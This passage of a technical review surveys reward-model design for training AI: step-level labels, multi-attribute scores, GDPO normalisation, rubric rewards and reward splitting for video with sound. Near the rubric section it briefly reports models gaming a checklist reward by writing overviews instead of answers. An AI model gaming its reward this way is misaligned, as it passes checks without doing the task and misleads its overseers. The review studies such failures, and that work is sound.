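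### Whether people need to mark the place

No experiment described so far compares human marks with automatic ones while keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where a solution has clear steps and each step is right or wrong. Developers train models to score these steps, using labels from people, language models, or Monte Carlo estimation. In Monte Carlo estimation, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the correct answer becomes the step's score.

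*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained on human, language-model and Monte Carlo labels. Those trained on human labels were the best at finding the faulty step, although they had the least data. Those trained on language-model labels came next, and those trained on Monte Carlo labels came last despite having the most data. *SCAN* (2025) explains that Monte Carlo labels are noisy because the model that finishes the solution also makes mistakes, so it may fail after a correct step or recover after a wrong one. Under a common rule, a step counts as correct if even one attempt succeeds.

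Nikulkov's reward model, which learned only from whether final answers were correct, also did worse than a model trained on labelled steps. They scored 44.9 and 78.3 out of 100, respectively, on ProcessBench, a test of finding the faulty step. The higher-scoring model was nine times as large, so the labels don't account for the whole gap.

Finding errors and training a better model are separate goals, though. Monte Carlo labels did better than human labels when the task was to pick the best of eight solutions, though they had done worse at finding errors. This is possibly because the Monte Carlo score estimates the chance of ending with the right answer, which is what matters when choosing a solution. And when Nikulkov used the improved mid-answer scores as PPO's forecasts, the trained model was no better than one from the ordinary setup, winning 33.7% of comparisons and losing 34.3%. The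 benefit was efficiency, since one network could serve as both reward model and value model.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a stronger negative result in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They trained small models on mathematics problems with GRPO, an algorithm that has no value model and gives every token of a solution the same credit, so dense rewards ought to help most there. They cut each solution at five points, estimated the chance of success at each point by Monte Carlo, and rewarded each segment for the change in that chance.

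After the same number of updates, the dense reward led the plain reward by 1.5 percentage points. But the extra attempts took up 91% of the tokens that the model generated. With the same number of tokens, the dense reward allowed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for the plain reward. It finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. A version with one attempt per cut instead of four still trailed by 2.2 points at equal training time.

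Much of that computation comes from sampling, which a trained reward model avoids. Wu and colleagues' three reward models added only about 1% to training time. Mathematics also has an exact final reward, while an overall label from a person is noisy and mixes several qualities. The result is therefore stronger evidence against one way of producing dense rewards than against human marks. It does show that an advantage per update, which is the first evidence in favor of most of these methods, can disappear once computation is counted.

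For ordinary text, it is hard to justify human marks as a way of speeding up training, because software can spread a reward across the text with little effort and sometimes with good results. But a person who marks the sentence containing an error can add information that the overall labels lack. Spreading a score only divides up what the reward model has learned, so if annotators never noticed that 20 psi was wrong, the score won't fall at that sentence.

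An annotator has to spot an error before marking it, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers often failed to do so. Wu and colleagues' annotators had passed a qualification test, were given the relevant passages, and agreed on 92% of sentences. A developer who wants to know where the factual errors are may gain more from giving annotators a reliable source to check than from giving them a way to mark errors in the text.

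## Training experiments that score each quality separately

Annotators can score each quality of an output instead of marking where it goes wrong. A multi-attribute reward model learns from these scores and predicts a separate score for each quality. Wu and colleagues' models for relevance, facts and completeness did this, but their experiment also changed where in the text the rewards were applied.

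An ordinary reward model needs only a small change to predict several scores, though combining them afterwards is harder. The final layer produces one number per attribute instead of a single number, and training reduces the squared difference between each prediction and the annotators' score.

### From several scores back to one

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each output or segment, so a developer has to turn the attribute scores into one number. The usual way is a weighted sum. Suppose the steps count for half of a bicycle guide's reward, and the picture and the narration for a quarter each:

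| Attribute | Weight | Guide A | Guide B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the steps | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Sharpness of the picture | 0.25 | 2 | 9 |
| Pace of the narration | 0.25 | 8 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The annotator's six scores show that guide A needs a better picture and that guide B lacks a step. But each guide's scores add up to the same total, so the policy model gets the same reward for both. The developer has paid for information that training doesn't use.

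Summing the scores loses less information than it seems to if the weights are right. Two guides that users would value equally should get equal rewards, and over thousands of guides the sum still favours sharp pictures, because a guide with a sharper picture scores higher than an otherwise identical one. But the model needs many outputs to learn this, even though the annotator had already identified the fault in this guide.

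A developer can also fit the weights to data so that the combined score predicts people's overall verdicts. This is conjoint analysis again, and it has the same difficulties when attributes occur together or when the list leaves one out.

A third option is to set a threshold, such as counting the picture and the narration only when the steps score at least 8. A then keeps its 7.0 and B falls to 3.5. Under this rule, a sharp picture can't make up for a missing step, whereas a weighted sum can prevent that only by giving the picture almost no weight. The rule is also abrupt, since lowering the threshold to 7 would restore B's full 7.0.

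### Normalising each reward before adding

Some training algorithms lose more information after the scores have been added. GRPO, the algorithm in Singh and colleagues' mathematics experiments, samples a group of outputs for each request and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and compute the advantage from the total.

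*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation of the total rewards can remove the difference between a large lead and a small one. In its example, two outputs are each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If one output passes both tests and the other passes neither, the totals are 2 and 0, and the advantages are +0.71 and −0.71. If the better output passes only one test, the totals are 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same.

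*Decomposer* (2026) points out that adding the rewards first also lets the one with the widest spread dominate the total, whatever weights the developer intended. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reward for correctness ranges from −3 to 3, while the reward for format ranges only from 0 to 1.

GDPO instead applies the formula to each reward separately before adding the results. It then rescales the totals across all the requests in the batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before this rescaling, the output that passes both tests now gets +1.41, and the one that passes a single test gets +0.71.

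This doesn't help when two outputs have exactly opposite faults. If one guide passes only on its steps and the other only on its picture, the first gets +0.71 for steps and −0.71 for the picture, the second gets the reverse, and both totals are zero. Liu and colleagues present a similar case as one that GDPO can distinguish. In it, three outputs score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. With equal weights, though, GDPO's formula gives all three outputs a total of zero.

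GDPO can separate opposite faults when one kind of success is rarer than the other. Here are the advantages for a group of four guides, before the rescaling across the batch:

| Guide | Steps complete | Picture sharp | Added first (GRPO) | Normalised first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | No | No | −1.50 | −1.37 |

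Guide 1 gets the largest advantage because complete steps are rare in this group, not because anyone decided that steps matter more. Extra reward for a rare success is a side effect of the arithmetic, though it may help a model learn something difficult.

#### What the change achieved

In the first experiment, small language models learned to call external software in a prescribed format. Over five runs with the smallest model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler fix: not dividing by the standard deviation. That restores the difference between passing one test and passing two, but the model then never learned the format (0% of outputs were correctly formatted), so having more distinct advantages is evidently not enough by itself.

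The results in mathematics are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the smallest model got 29.4% right with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that GRPO caused while shortening the answers. For two larger models on five tests each, GDPO was more accurate in five of the ten comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in every comparison.

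These experiments also show that changing a weight can have little effect on the result. When the researchers cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed, because the model still learned to write briefly first, which is easier than learning to be right. A threshold that gave the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With it, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO improved from 53.1% to 57.7% on AIME, and its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Wu and colleagues got a large effect from changing the weight on relevance, so weights sometimes work as intended, but developers have to check whether they do.

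*APE* (2026) has since adopted GDPO for generating and editing images, with an AI model scoring each picture on several criteria. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, programs computed all the rewards, so there was no annotator disagreement or halo effect. The experiments test what happens to accurate scores once a developer has them, but they don't test whether people's attribute scores are worth collecting.

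### Attribute ratings and choices on the same answers

Datasets of attribute ratings and datasets of pairwise choices usually contain different requests, answers and annotators, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the format. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of judgment on the same pairs of answers.

Annotators first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. They couldn't call a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid. Most pairs went to at least three people. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and dropped pairs where people disagreed widely or the average was near zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

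They used the results to train reward models of the same size from the same starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. To make use of how strongly people preferred an answer, they multiplied the usual loss by the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A pair with a "much better" answer therefore counts as much as three pairs with a "slightly better" one. The test was RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

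| Labels used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Choices without their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices with their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices without their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices with their strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and choices did about equally well once the choices included how strong each preference was. The four attributes besides helpfulness added nothing to the score. The gap between 92.4 and 93.0 is too small to show that they lowered it, since an accuracy of 93% on 3,000 pairs has a standard error of about half a point. RewardBench also tests only whether a model can pick the better answer, so it doesn't measure the other uses of predicting five scores, such as showing a developer that an answer is correct but long-winded.

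Developers usually discard the strength of a preference. Using it raised the score by 1.2 points when the model trained on choices alone, and by 1.0 points when it had first trained on ratings. The gain depends on how the loss uses the strength. An older method, which requires a wider gap between the two outputs' scores when the preference is stronger, scored 91.5, no better than ignoring the strength.

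Adding written reasons did not improve the results. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a justification like the annotators' and then name the better answer, and it scored 88.1. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when it named the better answer without a justification. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 human-written, free-form examples, and that more structured reasons might work better.

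#### Why they combined the two

The researchers found that ratings and choices contain partly different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to show such differences. However, a rating has a fixed meaning, so a 4 means that an answer is perfectly helpful regardless of which answer it is compared with. Scores learned from choices have no fixed meaning, and the best model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the test answers.

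Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model on helpfulness ratings first and then on choices. Moving the model's parameters further in the direction they had moved during the second stage raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1. Helpfulness is close to an overall verdict, so the best combination in this study joined two kinds of overall judgment. It didn't use the ratings of the other four attributes.

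The ratings and choices agreed far better here than in Bansal and colleagues' study. The correlation between preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90. But these annotators chose between the answers just after rating both, so they would naturally have tried to be consistent, whereas Bansal and colleagues gave the two tasks to different people.

### When attribute scores made predictions worse

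Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested attribute labels for images and got a mostly negative result. The labels ought to have been especially useful there, since a picture can be beautiful and still ignore the request.

The researchers used about 5,000 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had made for more than 1,300 requests. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they would be with it as a phone background, on a T-shirt or in a slide presentation. The researchers averaged these ratings into one overall score per image.

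One reward model learned to predict the overall score directly from numerical representations of the image and the request. In the others, a small neural network first predicted a score for each attribute, and a learned weighted sum then combined these into an overall score. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck because all the information has to pass through the attribute scores.

The two-stage models used up to 12 attributes. Eight described the image: distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing and funny. The other four described how well the image matched the objects, properties, actions and relations in the request.

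PaLI, a Google model that answers questions about images, scored the eight image qualities. For the other four attributes, software turned each request into questions, such as what fruit is in the picture, and a second model estimated from the image how likely the expected answers were. All the attribute labels therefore came from AI models of that time, so the experiment doesn't test fine-grained feedback from people.

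#### The overall scores won

The researchers tested how well each model separated images people liked from the others, using images it had not seen in training. The model trained on overall scores alone, with no attributes, did better than the two-stage models. Among the two-stage models, combining image qualities with the match to the request worked better than using image qualities alone.

The two-stage models did worse than the direct model even though they had the attribute labels to learn from as well as the same overall scores, possibly because they had to reduce each image to at most 12 numbers. The direct model could use anything in its representation of the image. If people liked an image for its composition, and no attribute captured composition, the second stage of a two-stage model could not recover that information.

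Better predictions on old images did not visibly improve the choice of new ones. Collins and colleagues had the direct model and the 12-attribute model score newly generated images, then asked people to compare the images each model scored highest. People preferred the direct model's image 25.6% of the time and the 12-attribute model's 24.9% of the time, and were unsure 49.5% of the time.

The same people compared the images on eight single attributes. They were unsure less often about distortion (31.3%), photorealism (37.5%) and brightness (43.6%) than about overall preference, and more often about the other five. They were unsure about "funny" in 98.6% of comparisons. Most of the images may not have been funny, so this figure probably doesn't mean that funniness is hard to judge. If few of them were funny, asking about it was not useful.

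#### A target with known attributes

With real preferences, nobody knows which attributes people had in mind, so Collins and colleagues ran a second experiment with preferences they made up themselves. A decision tree labelled each image "good" or "bad" by checking PaLI's scores for whether it was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. The researchers then trained reward models to predict these labels.

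| Attributes the model learned | Result compared with learning only the verdict |
|---|---|
| The three in the tree | Better |
| All eight image qualities | Better, but little or no improvement on the three |
| Only the five not in the tree | Much worse |

Attribute labels can therefore help a reward model if they cover the relevant attributes. Leaving those out was very damaging, but adding irrelevant ones did little harm. However, the set-up was as favourable to attribute labels as possible, because PaLI's scores both determined the target exactly and served as the labels, so the labels could not be wrong.

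#### Rival explanations

Several explanations fit the first experiment, and the second one only partly separates them.

PaLI's labels may have differed from people's judgments of the images. If PaLI labeled a picture captivating when most viewers found it dull, the reward model would learn from an incorrect label. The second experiment can't test this because it includes no human judgments.

The list may have left out what people cared about. The second experiment shows how much harm that can do, but not whether it happened in the first.

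The models may have been too simple. A weighted sum can't represent a rule such as "brightness matters only if the image isn't distorted", and the researchers kept the image and text representations fixed throughout. Attributes did help the same design in the second experiment, but its predictions were still imperfect even though the labels fully determined the answer.

The overall score may have been a poor target because it averages ratings for three different purposes. Someone who wants a plain slide background may dislike an image that would work well on a T-shirt.

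Finally, the attributes may add no information beyond the overall scores. Wang and colleagues' study provides some support for this explanation, since the four extra attributes didn't improve predictions of which answer was better even though people had supplied the attribute labels.

Given these explanations, the study is good evidence against expecting an improvement from adding a standard list of machine-scored attributes to overall ratings. It is much weaker evidence about labels from people, or from newer models that judge images more accurately than PaLI.

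### Rubrics as rewards

Both of those studies used the same attributes for every output. A rubric can list different attributes for each request, such as those that matter for changing a tyre or for a particular medical question.

In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each request and sorts them into four categories: essential, important, optional and pitfalls to avoid. Where possible, it works from a reference answer that an expert or a stronger model wrote. Another language model, the judge, then checks a new answer against each criterion and decides yes or no. The reward is the share of the points that the answer earns:

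reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria it meets) / (sum of all the weights).

The table below applies the paper's weights to a made-up rubric for the bicycle guides.

| Criterion | Weight | Guide A | Guide B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: includes every step in order | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Important: the picture shows where the lever goes | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Optional: the narration is unhurried | 0.3 | Yes | No |
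| Pitfall: doesn't suggest using a screwdriver as a lever | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 1.6 / 2.9 = 0.55 |

The wording of the criteria affects how reliably a judge can apply them. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends that each item be objective and cover only one aspect of quality. It aims above all to avoid rewarding an answer for requirements it hasn't met, because such rewards often do more harm in reinforcement learning than failing to reward requirements it has met.

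Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up the points, because fixed weights are hard to set well. The rubric therefore worked best as a reminder for a judge who still gave a single verdict.

#### How much the rubric contributed

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical requests from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and tested it on 1,000 others. Four of their training methods make it possible to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

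| Judge's instructions | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One mark, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| One mark, with a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom right cell, the language model used the reference answer to write the rubric. The rubric and the reference answer each raised the score by about eight points alone, and by twelve together. Physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, so a language model with a good reference answer wrote rubrics that worked about as well as theirs.

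HealthBench scores answers with physicians' rubrics, which favours a model trained on rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative improvement over a judge with no rubric or reference answer was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics only with marks from an AI judge, not with a reward model trained on people's choices, so their results don't show whether a rubric is better than pairwise comparisons.

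#### Rubrics against overall choices

Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) run a more direct test on images in *RubricRM*. Their reward model takes a request and two pictures. It writes a rubric of three to five criteria with weights that sum to 100%, scores both pictures from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and picks the picture with the higher weighted total.

The training data started as ordinary pairwise comparisons. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received each request, both pictures and the person's choice, then wrote a rubric and scores. The researchers discarded any rubric that gave a higher total to the picture the person had rejected. For comparison, they trained the same starting models to predict the person's choice from the same pairs without a rubric. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

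| Test | 4B model, choices only | 4B model, rubrics | 9B model, choices only | 9B model, rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation: MMRB2 | 65.1 | 70.1 | 66.4 | 70.3 |
| Generation: GenAI-Bench | 68.7 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 73.0 |
| Generation: GenAI-Bench, verified part | 77.8 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 83.2 |
| Editing: MMRB2 | 69.2 | 71.5 | 69.2 | 73.8 |
| Editing: EditReward | 39.4 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Editing: EditScore | 85.4 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 85.1 |

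Rubrics did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, usually by two to five points. This is the best evidence so far that breaking a verdict into criteria helps, and it needed no new human labels.

This result doesn't prove that the criteria themselves caused the improvement. The model trained on rubrics also learned from a much stronger model's explanations, and it wrote out an analysis before answering, while the other model answered immediately. Either difference could raise accuracy without separate scores. Writing reasons first doesn't always help, though. It made Wang and colleagues' model worse, but their reasons were free-form and came from people, while these had a fixed structure and came from a model.

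The rubrics also don't record why people chose as they did. Gemini was given each choice and had to write criteria that led to it. When Kan and colleagues had three models write rubrics for the same 400 choices, only about half of the criteria overlapped on average. The researchers warn against treating the criteria as causal explanations. A rubric can therefore be useful for prediction even if the person who chose picture A never thought about any of its criteria. The same is true of the features that Movva and colleagues extracted from old choices.

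Separate scores do make a different kind of training possible. After the first stage, Kan and colleagues rewarded their model for matching Gemini's scores on every criterion, not only for picking the right picture. In one example, the model correctly chose picture B but also scored B higher for depicting the theme, where the reference scores were higher for A. A reward based only on the final choice would not have penalised this mistake. This second stage added between 0.2 and 2.2 points.

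*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines rubrics with pairwise comparisons in a similar order to Wang and colleagues. The model first learned to write a rubric for a single image, check the image against each criterion and give it a score. Training on about 4,000 preference pairs then raised the model's accuracy on MMRB2 from 65.8% to 67.9% for generated images and from 53.0% to 58.2% for edited ones.

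At that second stage, a Bradley–Terry reward kept pushing the scores of preferred images up and those of rejected images down, even when the order was already right, until most scores were near the ends of the scale. So Bai and colleagues replaced it with a reward that stops growing once the two scores are far enough apart.

They also trained one image editor with their reward model and another with EditScore, which uses fixed criteria and has eight times as many parameters. The editors scored 4.52 and 4.51 on one test. Writing a new rubric for each case may have helped the smaller reward model match the larger one, but it didn't lead to clearly better pictures.

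#### Other ways to add up the points

A rubric that ends in a sum has the same problem as any other weighted sum, and several researchers have tried to replace that step. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from the design of examinations. In its standard form, the chance that an output of quality q meets a criterion is

P = σ(a × (q − b)),

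where b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates good outputs from bad ones. Each verdict then contributes a × (1 − P) to the reward if the output meets the criterion and −a × P if it doesn't. Two guides that each fail one criterion no longer tie unless the two criteria are equally informative. A small network estimates a and b from the text of the request and the criterion.

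Across four sets of tasks, this method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO. But it assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, so it treats a criterion that has little to do with the others as uninformative and gives it a low weight, even if users care about it. Picture sharpness, for example, might have little to do with whether the steps are complete.

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, group the rubric's criteria by meaning and train on one group at a time instead of adding up scores across the whole rubric. A search procedure picks the next group based on how the model is doing. On HealthBench, this method beat weighted sums for models of four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. *Open Rubric System* (2026) makes a separate pairwise comparison for each criterion and combines the results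 outside the judging model, where a developer can inspect and change the rule for combining them.

#### What nobody wrote down

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, argues that a single score will always leave some qualities unexpressed, however carefully a developer designs it. Rubrics can leave qualities out too. An output loses no points for lacking a quality that isn't on the list, so reinforcement learning can make that quality worse while raising the total score. The made-up rubric for the bicycle guides has no item about length, so a guide with forty needless steps could still get full marks.

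Models exploit such gaps. In early experiments for the checklist paper, some models learned to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, apparently because the overview satisfied the checklist items. According to the paper, an earlier project had a similar problem and solved it by adding three hand-picked instructions to every case. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies this kind of gaming, deducts up to half a point from the training reward for answers longer than 4,096 tokens. For both fixes, researchers had to add a requirement that was not on the original list.

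Generic lists leave out even more. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed rubric for all requests, with items such as being concise and containing correct information. It did worse than rubrics for individual requests because it missed what each request needed and how answers to that request usually fail. Similarly, the reward model in Collins and colleagues' second experiment failed when its attributes didn't include the ones that decided the verdict.

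An overall choice doesn't depend on a list of qualities written beforehand, so it will reflect an annotator's annoyance at forty needless steps even if nobody thought of length. A rubric can do better on problems that annotators miss, such as the 20 psi for a road tyre, because it can include the correct pressure from a reliable reference answer as an item for the judge to check every time.

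## Training experiments on outputs that combine video, sound and text

Credit assignment is more concrete for a video with sound, because the model that generates it often has separate parts for the picture and the sound. In LTX-2, an open model used as the starting point for two of the experiments below, one branch produces the picture and another produces the sound. Both start with random noise and remove it step by step while exchanging information. After a clip receives a reward, training can adjust either branch or both, but an overall label doesn't show which branch was responsible for the reward.

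### When the winner has the worse sound

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *JavisDiT++*, applied DPO to a small model that generates clips a few seconds long from a text description. (They are not the group behind GDPO.) In simplified notation, their loss is

loss = −log σ(β(picture) × g(picture) + β(sound) × g(sound)).

Here g(picture) measures how far training has moved the model towards the winning clip's picture and away from the losing clip's, and g(sound) measures the same for the sound. Each β sets the weight of its component. The loss falls when either g rises, so training moves the model towards the winner's sound even when that sound is poor, the same problem as with bicycle guide A and its blurred picture. At the start of training, when both g's are zero, the gradient on g(sound) has size β(sound)/2 for every pair, whatever the clips sound like.

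Suppose a developer scores two clips from 0 to 10 and picks the winner by the average:

| | Picture | Sound | Fit between them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7.0 |
| Clip 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.0 |

Clip 1 wins the comparison, so the model learns to produce its sound even though the other clip's sound is better. Liu and colleagues avoid this by keeping a pair only if one clip is better on all of picture, sound and fit, so they would discard this pair.

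The experiment started with 30,000 captions of real videos. For each caption, the model generated three clips, and the real video served as a fourth candidate. Automatic scorers then rated the quality of the picture and the sound, how well each matched the caption, and how well the two matched each other in content and timing. This produced about 25,000 pairs, none of them chosen by people.

The researchers compared this rule with averaging all the scores, using 1,000 test prompts. Lower is better on all three measures below. The first two measure how far the generated pictures and sounds are from real ones, and the third, DeSync, automatically estimates how far the sound runs ahead of or behind the picture.

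| Rule for picking the winner | Picture | Sound | Synchrony error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 221.3 | 5.51 | 0.807 |
| Highest average | 199.7 | 5.28 | 0.810 |
| Leads on picture, sound and fit | 198.5 | 5.32 | 0.776 |
| Same rule, without real videos | 234.7 | 5.43 | 0.833 |

Averaging left the synchrony error almost unchanged, while the stricter rule reduced it by about 4%. A second version of each rule, based on rankings instead of scores, gave nearly the same errors (0.810 for averaging and 0.773 for the stricter rule), so the difference probably isn't due to chance in one run.

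The reason the stricter rule helped is less certain. The model trained with averaging produced slightly better sound, which is evidence against the idea that averaging did harm by teaching it bad sound. The improvement might come entirely from the stricter rule's additional requirement that the winner lead on fit, since an average can favour a badly synchronised clip that looks and sounds good. Testing a rule that required a lead only on fit would have distinguished the two explanations.

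The real videos supplied about 70% of the winners, and without them picture quality and synchrony were worse than before preference training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the generated clips were too similar to one another to guide the model. In a separate test, volunteers preferred the model with preference training to the one without it, but they didn't compare the two rules.

### Sending each reward to the part that earned it

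The stricter rule discards a lot of data. If picture, sound and fit are unrelated, the same clip is better on all three in only a quarter of pairs. Mixed clips also seem to be common. *OmniNFT* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,400 clips with LTX-2, eight for each prompt. In nearly half of them, the picture was better than the group average and the sound worse, or the other way round. That is about the share one would expect if picture quality and sound quality were unrelated.

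They keep these clips and divide the reward instead. In their example, a clip's picture earns an advantage of −0.4 and its sound an advantage of +0.3. Adding the two gives −0.1, and an ordinary method sends that total to both branches, which slightly discourages the sound even though it was good. Zhang and colleagues send each branch only the rewards that concern it:

advantage for the picture branch = A(picture) + A(fit),

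advantage for the sound branch = A(sound) + A(fit).

Both branches receive the reward for fit because either one can cause a mismatch. One refinement reduces the influence of the picture's errors on the early layers of the sound branch, which mostly deal with sound alone. Another gives extra weight to the regions of the picture that the sound branch attends to, such as a speaker's mouth. Higher scores are better for both picture and sound here.

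| Training | Picture | Sound | Synchrony error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 before this training | 2.038 | 5.197 | 0.569 |
| Same total to both branches (GDPO) | 3.209 | 5.523 | 0.412 |
| Separate rewards for each branch | 3.264 | 5.399 | 0.322 |
| Plus protection of early sound layers | 3.246 | 5.917 | 0.334 |
| Plus weight on important regions | 3.326 | 5.715 | 0.269 |

The third row isolates the effect of dividing the reward. The synchrony error fell by more than a fifth, picture quality hardly changed, and sound quality got slightly worse. As in *JavisDiT++*, separate credit improved the fit between the components more than the components themselves.

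Part of the reason may be that fit is one of three terms in the shared total but one of two in each branch's own total. If the terms are unrelated and vary equally, fit's correlation with the total rises from 0.58 (1/√3) to 0.71 (1/√2). Dividing the reward therefore also puts more emphasis on fit, which a developer could do instead by raising fit's weight in the shared total. Zhang and colleagues didn't report that comparison. Synchrony was also one of their training rewards, so the model may partly have learned what gets a high score from the scorer.

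#### What one developer rewards

Alibaba's DreamX team uses the same division for a public model with 7 billion parameters. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in their technical report, *DreamX-Creator 1.0*, that one global reward can't show whether the picture, the sound or the connection between them improved. They separately reward picture quality, sound quality, consistency with the prompt and synchrony.

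After this training, the synchrony error fell from 0.190 to 0.135, while picture quality barely changed (0.6568 to 0.6573). Three of the four measures of sound improved slightly. But the share of wrong words in generated speech rose from 11.1% to 12.3%, possibly because no reward measured the words closely enough. Zhu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They don't compare the method with a single global reward, so their report is evidence of what a developer chose to do but doesn't show that the choice was better.

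#### Changing one component at a time

Dividing the reward doesn't establish whether the picture or the sound is responsible for a good fit. A scene with a steady hum is easier to match than one with many separate impacts, so a high score for fit may reflect an easy picture rather than well-timed sound. *AV-GRPO* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by holding one component fixed. The model generates a clip, keeps its sound, and produces a group of new pictures for that sound. Training then updates only the picture branch. After four training steps the roles switch, and the model produces several sounds for one picture.

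Within a group, the fixed sound adds the same amount to every clip's reward. Suppose the sound is worth 6, and three pictures are worth 5, 7 and 9. The totals are 11, 13 and 15. Subtracting the average, 13, leaves −2, 0 and +2, the same as if the sound had not been scored. Differences in how well picture and sound fit can come only from the picture, because every clip has the same sound. Xu and colleagues keep every intermediate stage of the sound fixed, as well as the finished version, because the sound and picture branches influence each other throughout generation.

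They tested the method on LTX-2.3, a later version of LTX-2. GDPO reduced the synchrony error from 0.757 to 0.708, and the new method reduced it to 0.607. Sound quality rose from 5.10 to 5.41 with GDPO and to 5.80 with the new method, while the picture improved only slightly with either. A version of the new method that trains only a small set of added parameters reduced the synchrony error further, to 0.554, but made the picture slightly worse than before training.

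The new method also gives the two branches different noise levels and loss weights, so fixing a component may not explain the whole gain. It also needed a safeguard against the sound drifting too far from the prompt. When that happens, training temporarily ignores sound quality and synchrony and rewards only the match with the prompt.

Xu and colleagues used automatic scores, but the same design would make people's choices more informative. If two bicycle guides differ only in their narration, an overall label gives one full bit of information about which narration works better in that guide, compared with 0.19 bits in the simplified example in the theory section.

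### When good parts don't fit together

Separate scores for picture and sound can't measure how well the two match, however accurate each score is. For example, a video about inflating a tyre might show either a hand pump or an electric compressor, with the sound of either one. The picture is sharp and the sound is clear in all four combinations.

| | Sound of a hand pump | Sound of a compressor |
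|---|---|---|
| Picture of a hand pump | Matches | Doesn't match |
| Picture of a compressor | Matches neither action nor machine | Matches |

Suppose a clip's total is a score for its picture plus a score for its sound. The two matching clips together contain both pictures and both sounds, and so do the two mismatched clips. Their combined totals must therefore be equal:

(hand picture + hand sound) + (compressor picture + compressor sound) = (hand picture + compressor sound) + (compressor picture + hand sound).

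No choice of separate scores for picture and sound can rank both matching clips above both mismatched ones. That ranking requires a term that depends on picture and sound together, which is the kind of interaction that complicates conjoint analysis.

Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VA-Judger*, make a broader version of this argument, saying that people judge a clip as a whole and that their preferences don't break down into independent judgments of each component. A clip can have well-timed sound but show the wrong event, or look beautiful but have music with the wrong mood. They therefore trained a reward model on people's choices between whole clips.

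### Learning from choices and the reasons for them

Annotators compared two clips made from the same prompt, chose the better one, and marked which of five qualities explained their choice: match with the prompt, consistency between picture and sound, sound quality, picture quality, and completeness. In 9,146 of the pairs, both clips came from the same model, so the differences were often subtle.

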